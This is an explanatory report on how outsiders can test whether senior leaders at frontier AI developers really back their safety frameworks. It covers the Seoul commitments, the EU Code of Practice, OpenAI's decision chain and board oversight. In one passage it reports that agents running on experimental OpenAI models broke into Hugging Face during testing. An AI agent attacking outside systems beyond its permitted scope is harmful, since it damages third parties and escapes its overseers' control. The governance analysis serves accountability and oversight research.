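# Verifying that AI developers' safety commitments have genuine senior leadership backing

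## What leadership backing means and why a signature does not prove it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several have published safety frameworks since September 2023, and since May 2024 twenty companies have agreed to a common set of voluntary safety commitments that the British and South Korean governments secured. A company's senior leaders set its release dates and budgets, so they largely determine whether it follows these documents. Governments, customers, investors and rival developers therefore want to know whether those leaders support the commitments, and most of them have to judge this from outside the company.

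A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares the twelve frameworks METR knew of in December 2025. Most of them use thresholds. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Nine of the twelve developers set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve address accountability, though METR describes that element as intentions to put oversight in place.

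Senior leadership here means the chief executive and the executives who can approve or stop a model. The board of directors is separate; it supervises those executives and can usually replace the chief executive. The distinction matters because the two groups can lack different information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information gap between the staff who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including senior management and the board, who may not be able to see whether the company follows it. A chief executive can therefore vouch for a framework in good faith and still be wrong about the company's compliance.

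### The four parts of backing

Leadership backing means that senior leaders own the safety framework, fund it, review how it works, and follow it when they have to give something up to do so. An outsider can test each part separately.

Ownership means that a named executive holds decision rights and answers for the result. Decision rights are the formal power to approve, delay, override or stop a model's training, internal use or release. A useful test is who could have stopped the company's last release. If the only candidates are advisers whom the chief executive may ignore, the chief executive owns the framework, even if the organisation chart names someone else.

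Funding includes staff, money, computing power and time. Even a safety team with a generous budget cannot run a month of tests if it has only four days before launch. Review means that leaders regularly check whether the framework works in practice and hear about it when it does not.

The fourth part is conduct under pressure. Following a framework may mean launching late, losing revenue or letting a competitor take the lead. A company can put the other three parts in place with little sacrifice when it isn't under such pressure, but nobody can observe the fourth until the framework conflicts with the commercial plan.

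A developer can easily have some of these parts without the others. It may name a responsible executive but give her no staff, or spend heavily on safety research while the chief executive routinely overrides the results. A single verdict of "committed" or "not committed" does not show which parts are missing.

### The Seoul commitments

The demand for leadership accountability in AI policy comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the two host governments of the AI Seoul Summit announced on its opening day, 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists sixteen companies. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and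 the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, holds an archived copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first outcome concerns risk. Companies undertake to assess their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The second concerns accountability. Its only paragraph, the sixth, commits companies to adhere to the first five, including by developing and continuously reviewing their internal governance and by assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The third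 concerns transparency.

This text touches on all four parts of backing. It mentions roles and responsibilities (ownership), sufficient resources (funding) and continuous review, and its promise to withhold a model that cannot be made safe is a promise to follow the framework even when doing so hurts the developer. But it does not define "sufficient", require the responsible person to be an executive, or mention the board.

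The provisions for checking compliance are even weaker, with no auditor and no penalty. Companies agree in the seventh paragraph to be publicly transparent about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". They agree in the eighth to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders take part.

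It is also unclear whose promise it was. The signatories are organisations, and the text names no individuals. Representatives of thirteen of the original sixteen signatories welcomed the agreement in the press release, but only three were chief executives (of Zhipu.ai, the Technology Innovation Institute and Cohere). Most of the others were lawyers, policy heads or other senior officers, and xAI's was a safety adviser. A press release is a poor record of who made a decision, so the other chief executives' absence from it does not show that they were indifferent. But the signature alone gives an outsider no evidence about whether any particular leader backed the agreement.

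Companies had until the next summit, held in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Ten months later, METR listed twelve companies that had published one. Eight of the twenty signatories were not on its list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. METR may use a stricter definition of a framework than those companies would, but by its count they had not delivered the most easily checked item in the agreement. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government release but said regulation would have to accompany them.

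### Why policy and practice drift apart

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" when an organisation's formal policy does not govern what it does. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) introduced the idea to explain why so many organisations have elaborate rules and departments that bear little relation to their daily work. It argues that organisations adopt these structures because society expects them to. An organisation with the approved offices and programmes looks responsible, and so gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not the programmes work.

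The expected rules are general and often conflict with getting the work done. Close inspection would expose the conflict, so the organisation avoids inspecting closely. Meyer and Rowan describe managers delegating the activity to professionals and no longer looking at it, while goals become vague, data on results disappear, and evaluation becomes a ritual. Participants then rely on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. Meyer and Rowan expected this to be most common where outputs are hard to appraise, and they named research and development units along with schools. Safety work at an AI developer fits this description well, since the absence of a catastrophe may have nothing to do with the framework. Anyone designing a check should be aware that an organisation can make the check part of the ritual too.

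Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of gap. In policy–practice decoupling, a company adopts a rule and does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, the company follows the rule faithfully, but the rule does little for its stated purpose. They argued that outside pressure for accountability is pushing organisations to bring practice into line with policy, and that the means–ends gap has become the more common and consequential of the two. An AI developer would have a means–ends gap if it ran every test in its framework on schedule but the tests missed a dangerous capability. Leadership backing mainly guards against the policy–practice gap, since leaders can fully support a framework that does not work.

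Most early evidence for decoupling came from case studies. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) measured it across many companies using stock repurchase programmes, in which a company announces that it will buy back a given number of its own shares. Anyone can count how many it then buys. Investors liked these announcements, which suggested that managers would return spare cash to shareholders instead of spending it on expansion or perks. But announcing a programme does not oblige a company to buy any shares.

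The study covered 412 large and medium-sized US firms, which adopted 544 repurchase plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each year a plan was open, Westphal and Zajac divided the shares the firm bought by the shares available for purchase under the plan. The average was 9 percent a year. Plans ran over several years, so this figure understates how much of their plans firms eventually completed. The study's measure of firms' earlier programmes is closer to a final completion rate, and it implies that on average 57 percent of the planned shares went unbought.

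To study which firms fell short, Westphal and Zajac built an index of the chief executive's power over the board from four facts: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Firms with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their plans. So did firms whose directors sat on the boards of other companies that had not carried out theirs. Westphal and Zajac interpreted the second pattern as leaders learning from one another that announcing a plan was enough. The effect of power by itself was small, roughly 0.4 percentage points a year for a typical difference between firms, but it was larger where the firm had such board connections or had failed to carry out earlier plans.

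Westphal and Zajac had earlier found a similar pattern in executive pay. Companies adopted long-term incentive plans ostensibly to tie executives' pay to performance, but 54 percent of the plans never led to a single grant of shares. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that early adopters were more likely to be sincere, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy. If AI developers behave the same way, a framework from 2023, before anyone expected one, is better evidence of intent than one written to meet the Seoul deadline.

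Buybacks are very different from AI safety, which limits the comparison, but they show that well-known companies can leave a written, board-approved policy largely unexecuted even while professional investors are watching. Outsiders judging safety commitments have no equivalent to the share counts those investors could use.

### Three kinds of evidence and what they weigh

Evidence about leadership backing comes in three kinds. Stated evidence is what leaders say, in pledges, interviews and the framework itself. Structural evidence is the roles, powers and budgets that exist on paper. Conduct evidence is what leaders have done. In a share buyback, for example, the announcement is stated evidence, the board's written authorisation is structural evidence, and the purchase of shares is conduct evidence.

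Signs of leadership backing carry different weight because some are easier for an uncommitted leader to produce than others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this precise. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not taken from any survey of AI companies.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company's leaders are committed or uncommitted, so the starting belief is 50 percent. Suppose also that 95 percent of committed leaders would sign a public pledge, and that 90 percent of uncommitted leaders would sign it too, since signing is cheap and refusing looks bad. After seeing a signature, the observer's belief that the leaders are committed should be

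(0.95 × 0.50) / (0.95 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51 percent.

Now suppose the leaders do something costly for safety, such as holding back a finished model, which 60 percent of committed and 15 percent of uncommitted leaders would do in the same position. The belief becomes

(0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.300 / 0.375 = 80 percent.

The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is about 1.06 for the pledge and 4 for the costly act. A signature is little evidence of commitment because nearly every leader signs, committed or not. The table adds a structural example, which also uses invented rates, and shows what the observer should believe if the evidence is absent.

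| Evidence (illustrative) | Committed leaders who show it | Uncommitted leaders who show it | Belief if present | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed pledge | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Written power for a safety executive to stop a release | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| Costly act for safety | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |

As the last column shows, a refusal to sign changes the belief much more than a signature does, so a pledge is useful mainly for showing who does not sign. The absence of a costly act counts against leaders only if they faced a choice in which safety would have cost them a lot. If a company has never faced such a choice, its conduct provides no evidence either way. A seemingly costly act can also mislead. If a developer cites safety as the reason for delaying a model that was not ready to sell anyway, the delay cost little, and far more than 15 percent of uncommitted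 leaders would have announced it.

### The case for taking pledges seriously

A reasonable objection is that this understates the value of public promises. A pledge gives employees, journalists and legislators a specific sentence to cite against the company, so backing out does more damage to its reputation. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, came close to this view in the UK government release when he said he expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

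The 90 percent figure in the example is open to dispute. If fear of later embarrassment kept half of all uncommitted leaders from signing, the same signature would raise the estimated probability of real commitment to about 66 percent. A pledge may also change behaviour without revealing motive, because a leader who signed for appearances may keep the promise to avoid bad publicity. Meyer and Rowan denied that ceremony is fraud. They thought that displays of confidence commit the participants to making things work behind the scenes. Safety staff hired to make a framework look respectable might likewise come to take it seriously.

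The reputational argument holds only if somebody notices the retreat and cares. The corporate record is discouraging. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, followed more than 400 corporations over ten years and concluded that symbolic governance measures could win significant positive reactions from shareholders and also deter more substantive reform. AI developers have weakened some of their pledges, and assessors who score the labs have found stated commitments an unreliable guide to what the labs do. A pledge probably does discourage retreat somewhat, but how much depends on the checks around it, and the Seoul text provides few.

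A sincere leader may still run a poor programme, so poor practice alone does not show that leadership backing is missing. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them, and found that among firms under identical pressure, practice departed from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units worked out their own responses without coordinating across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or could arise without anyone intending it. An outsider who finds that a developer skipped a promised test therefore still has to learn whether senior leaders ordered the omission, tolerated it or never heard of it.

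## Executives who own the safety framework

An outsider trying to learn why a developer skipped a test first has to know who made the decision, and clear ownership makes that known in advance. Most public evidence about ownership is about formal structure, such as job titles, committee names and reporting lines, so a good check compares the formal arrangement with at least one real decision.

### How the EU Code of Practice divides responsibility

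The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*) contains a detailed template for assigning responsibility. The Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Measure 8.1 of the safety and security chapter divides the management of "systemic risk" (the Code's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models) into four responsibilities.

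| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who holds it in a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises the company's risk management | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
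| Support and monitoring | Helps with risk management, checks it and carries out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the risk management is adequate | A chief audit executive or head of internal audit, for example, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Under this template, the owners have a conflict of interest by design. A head of research wants to train and release better models, but also decides what to train and can change the plan early. Someone outside the project can often object only once the model exists. The safeguard is the executive in the monitoring role, who must not run research or product development. A head of research can therefore own the risk but cannot also supervise the risk assessments.

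The template leaves room for weak arrangements. Companies that follow it are presumed to have met the measure, but they may allocate the work differently if that suits their structure. Owners can delegate lower-level responsibilities to operational managers, who may have little influence over a launch. Most importantly, none of the four descriptions mentions the power to stop a release, so a company could appoint an owner for every risk and still leave release decisions to somebody else.

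Measure 8.1 also sets no timetable for reporting. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice*, which covers the security of ordinary companies' computer systems, calls for formal reports at least every quarter, and it is easy to check whether those reports exist. It also calls for an executive director and a non-executive director to own cyber risk, and for regular two-way dialogue with the chief information security officer.

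### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI last revised its safety framework, the 2023 Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, examines the evidence on each model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's recommendations as ranging from approving a deployment to requesting more evaluation or stronger protections. The group cannot enforce them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. An appendix defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates.

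The chain therefore ends with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or his delegate. If the advisers object to a release and he disagrees, the release goes ahead unless the board intervenes. OpenAI allocates decision rights clearly, and more clearly than some competitors do. But the advisers' independence matters a great deal, because their written objection may be the only obstacle to a release he wants. Outsiders have had trouble judging that independence. When OpenAI published the revised framework, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that it did not identify the group's members. A spokesperson said only that the group had been working under Sandhini Agarwal for two months.

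In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns responsibility mainly to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's directors also oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The document doesn't name an executive who approves releases, and instead refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

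OpenAI's document lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the update process. None of these powers lets the holder delay a model. Of the responsibilities in Measure 8.1, the document clearly assigns oversight, but it does not say which executives are responsible for ownership or monitoring. The closest it comes to assurance is a reference to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of a fuller framework, so a version that outsiders cannot read may name these executives.

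Changes among OpenAI's safety staff make it more pressing to ask who monitors whom. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was hiring a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety leader, left after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in 2026. *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reported that Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him and that the safety department would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger, saying safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

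Chen's argument is a good reason to give ownership to a head of research under the EU template, but it does not work for monitoring. Glaese's title covers research as well as safety. If she runs research, OpenAI can follow the template only by having another executive oversee risk assessment. The head of preparedness could do this only if the position is senior enough and its reporting line does not pass through Glaese.

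Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remained. A dated organisation chart and a list of the team's current assessments would settle the matter.

### The rewrite after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company presented the change as a wider tightening of standards. It had also concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for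 cyber capabilities, "Critical". Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing power.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework by mid-November. Its 1 September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). The company was still "working on a framework" to codify this. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, and none announces a new Preparedness Framework.

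The clearest account of the new process is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The added reviews give people more chances to stop a model, including before release. This is valuable because the Hugging Face incident began during internal testing. But according to the post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Taken literally, "may" would let a model advance without the group's advice, though it could equally be loose wording in a blog post. Readers of the new framework should check whether the group's review is compulsory at each stage and who can waive it.

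Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Glaese as saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements. Her statement suggests that safety requirements can stop work at OpenAI, but readers cannot tell from it who ordered the stop or who could lift it.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

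The other developers' frameworks, as they stood in spring 2026, vary widely in how precisely they identify who decides. Anthropic's leaves the final decision to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. By the EU template, a chief science officer is well placed to own the risk but badly placed to monitor it. Still, outsiders have two named people to question. The most useful question is what happens when the two disagree, because an officer who must give way to the chief executive is only an adviser.

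Google DeepMind relies on several councils and does not name one person who makes the final decision. An outsider might learn that a council approved a model without learning which members could have refused, or whose view prevails if two councils disagree. Large companies often make decisions this way. Google may well have an internal rule for who decides, but until it publishes one, outsiders cannot tell which executive owns a given release.

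Meta names its Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer also leads the organisation that builds Meta's models, which fits the Code's expectations for an owner, although Meta did not sign the Code. The director's title suggests the monitoring role. Directors normally rank well below chief officers, so the director's independence depends on being able to take disagreements with the Chief AI Officer directly to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, or to the board.

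xAI uses the term "risk owners" but does not define who makes the final decision. The term sounds like ownership and may amount to much less. An engineer responsible for reducing the risk of biological misuse, for example, could do everything the job requires and have no influence on whether the model ships that week.

### Tracing one release

An outsider can test any of these arrangements by following a single past release through the company.

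1. **Choose the release.** The outsider should pick it, since a company would naturally offer its best-documented case. A model close to a risk threshold is the most informative, because safety and the launch date were most likely to conflict.
2. **Name everyone who could have stopped it.** Use the version of the framework in force at the time, and leave out people who could only give advice.
3. **Obtain the safety recommendation and the decision, both with dates.** A recommendation written after the company had announced the launch had little chance of affecting it.
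4. **Look for overrides.** Where the decision departs from the recommendation, find the decider's written reasons and check whether the board received them.
5. **Ask what else the decider was responsible for.** If the same person would have missed a performance target by delaying the launch, find out who assessed the risk independently.

An override does not prove bad faith, because advisers can be too cautious. A leader who rejects their advice, explains why and informs the board is using decision rights properly. A complete absence of overrides can also be worrying. The leaders may always have accepted good advice, or the advisers may have learned to recommend only what the leaders wanted. Earlier drafts of the recommendations and separate interviews with the advisers help show which happened.

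Astra would be a good release to trace. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated it as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and it released the model that month. Under the April 2025 framework, Altman, his delegate or the board could have stopped the release. The third step is harder because OpenAI worded its conclusion as something "we now believe", which doesn't identify who recommended the designation or who accepted the remaining risk. There should be an internal record, though, because OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it documents a justification for treating a model's systemic risks as acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". The documents to request are that justification and the group's own recommendation.

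Even a government may have difficulty getting it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable given OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. To trace that decision, the state would need to learn who made it and on what advice. It had served a subpoena in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing the news site CyberScoop, reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted external communications. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI responded that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and had published its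 own technical report and an independent one.

Access for outside experts may not fill the gap. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what its new external assessors may see, which includes model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers and engineers. This generous technical access would help an assessor judge whether the safeguards work, but the list does not mention records of executives' decisions.

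The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, is better placed. Under Measure 10.1 of the Code of Practice, signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and supply the information on request. But companies need not keep the information in one place and may compile it after the AI Office asks, which weakens the measure considerably. A summary written months later could leave out an objection that an adviser withdrew under pressure. The AI Office should therefore ask for the original messages and documents with their dates intact. A company can still defeat the test by making difficult decisions in conversation and writing down only the agreed result, so interviews matter as much as documents.

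### Pay as evidence of ownership

Pay can show whether an executive has a personal stake in safety. Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior leadership team's pay would depend on progress against the company's security plans. This shows that a large technology company can tie executive pay to security goals, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft rewards AI safety, because the plans concerned cybersecurity. Similarly, Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking by the staff who assess and reduce risk.

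Tying an executive's pay to safety is weak evidence of real backing unless the amounts are known. Suppose a hypothetical executive has a $2 million annual bonus, 15 percent of which depends on safety, and $50 million in company shares. Failing every safety goal would cost the executive $300,000. If launching on time raised the share price by 2 percent, the shares would gain $1 million. The executive would still be $700,000 better off launching, so the safety bonus would give them little reason to delay.

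It also matters what the bonus rewards. A bonus for finishing tests by a certain date encourages people to finish quickly, and a bonus for a low number of incidents encourages them to report fewer. A better design would let the board cut an executive's pay, including shares, if it later found that the executive had ignored a safety recommendation. To judge a scheme, an outsider needs to know how much of an executive's total pay is at risk, who decides whether the executive met the goal, and whether anyone has ever lost money under it. Companies listed on American stock exchanges generally have to describe their top executives' pay in public filings, but private companies don't, so outsiders have to rely on what those companies choose to disclose.

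### One executive or a committee

Many people would distrust leaving the final decision to one executive. At OpenAI that is the chief executive, who has as strong a reason to launch as anyone in the company, being also responsible for its revenue, fundraising and competitive position. A committee brings in other views and makes it harder for one person to hide a bad result.

Committees have a different weakness. Each member can assume that someone else has read the evidence closely, and afterwards each can point out that the others agreed. Which weakness is worse depends largely on how much sharing a decision reduces each person's willingness to object. The table gives invented figures for a model that is too dangerous to release, and assumes that committee members decide independently.

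| Who decides (illustrative) | Chance that each person objects | Chance that the model is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One executive with no launch target | 60% | 60% |
| One executive with a launch target | 30% | 30% |
| Majority of three who each feel fully responsible | 60% | 65% |
| Majority of three who rely on one another | 40% | 35% |
| Any one of three who rely on one another | 40% | 78% |

If each person objects with probability *p*, a majority of three stops the model with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. If any member can stop it alone, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. A majority of attentive members is slightly more likely to stop the model than one attentive executive. Once the members rely on one another, the committee is much less likely to stop it than that executive and only a little more likely than an executive with a launch target.

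Letting any member stop the model raises the figure sharply, but it also blocks more safe models. If each member would wrongly object to a safe model 10 percent of the time, the committee would block 27 percent of safe models, compared with 3 percent under majority voting. Few companies would tolerate the higher rate for long. The calculation also overstates the protection a committee provides when its members all report to the same chief executive. They will tend to object together or not at all, so three such people may provide little more protection than one.

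The best arrangement is probably a single named decider whose conflict of interest everyone acknowledges, and a separate executive who assesses the risk, makes a written recommendation and can take a disagreement directly to the board. This is close to Measure 8.1 but adds an explicit power to stop the release. It keeps the main advantage of a committee, a second opinion, while making clear who made the decision. It works only if the assessor can disagree safely. If the decider sets the assessor's pay and can remove the assessor at will, the assessor will soon tend to agree with the decider.

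## Boards and trusts that review the executives

A safety adviser who disagrees with the chief executive needs to be able to appeal to someone with more authority, which in most companies means only the board of directors. The board can dismiss the chief executive, set the chief executive's pay and order managers to hold back a model they want to sell. Directors who are not employees also have no launch target to meet. But their oversight is limited because they usually have other jobs, meet several times a year and learn about the company mainly from the people they supervise.

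To review a decision, a board committee needs information that managers have not selected, time to study it before the decision takes effect, enough expertise to find the decision's weak points, and the power to reverse it. If managers present their conclusions about each model and the directors only ask a few polite questions, the committee has received a briefing, not conducted a review. Outsiders tend to know most about the power to reverse decisions because it is the easiest of these conditions to write into a public document. But directors who can halt a release will seldom find a reason to do so if they see only the executives' summary.

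### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, after which Altman returned within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

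The directors kept their legal authority, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and the board could not make them stay. Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced him, later testified that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that she had pressed directors for a fuller justification. If the directors had been able to explain their reasons in detail, they might have kept more of the staff on their side, though Murati wanted Altman to stay despite her own complaints about him.

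An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted the dismissal. The episode still matters for safety oversight, because directors who rely on the chief executive for information cannot review safety properly once they stop believing him.

Later testimony suggests that the two problems overlapped. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* that Murati said Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Courthouse News reported that other former directors testified they had raised concerns about safety processes.

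These witnesses gave evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies, and Murati runs a competitor of OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle whether each account was accurate.

Firing a popular chief executive is an extreme step, and employees with valuable shares have strong reasons to resist it. Delaying one model for a month threatens them much less. A board may therefore find a specific, limited power over releases easier to use than the power to dismiss, even though dismissal is the stronger legal power.

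### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI now formally has such a power. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26 percent of the commercial company and appoints and removes all its directors. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, The Decoder reported that senior management would brief it on the safety evaluations of major releases.

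The committee's powers became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Attorney General agreed not to object, on conditions recorded in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Fortune (2025) described Kolter's oversight as a key part of the agreements with California and Delaware.

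Under the memorandum, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Route Fifty that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

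The memorandum describes the halting power as one the committee already had. It adds outside oversight by requiring OpenAI to give the attorney general the contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, noted that OpenAI had not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". An executive could narrow the committee's role considerably by classifying a disputed decision as an ordinary product matter.

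Kolter's access to information is also limited. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives what those directors regularly receive, plus anything else the board gets about safety. But this provision does not help him find a troubling test result that managers never send to the company's board.

Another paragraph requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask for full-time analysts to work for the committee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to oversight, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called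 the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". If the committee does lack staff, the Foundation's board is partly responsible, because it can insist on having them.

### Directors who sit on both boards

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the others were supervising a company they helped to direct. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". According to Not For Private Gain, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

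Directors who sit on both boards know the business better and hear its news directly, whereas managers could more easily keep a wholly separate board uninformed. But a director who has approved a launch plan for the company is poorly placed to question it for the Foundation. The memorandum's main remedy is annual training on these directors' duties to each board, which the company's own chief compliance officer delivers with outside lawyers.

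The agreements also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment fits the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which require at least two such directors, including Kolter. California's wording is less clear, because "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) could refer to someone who was already on the board in 2025.

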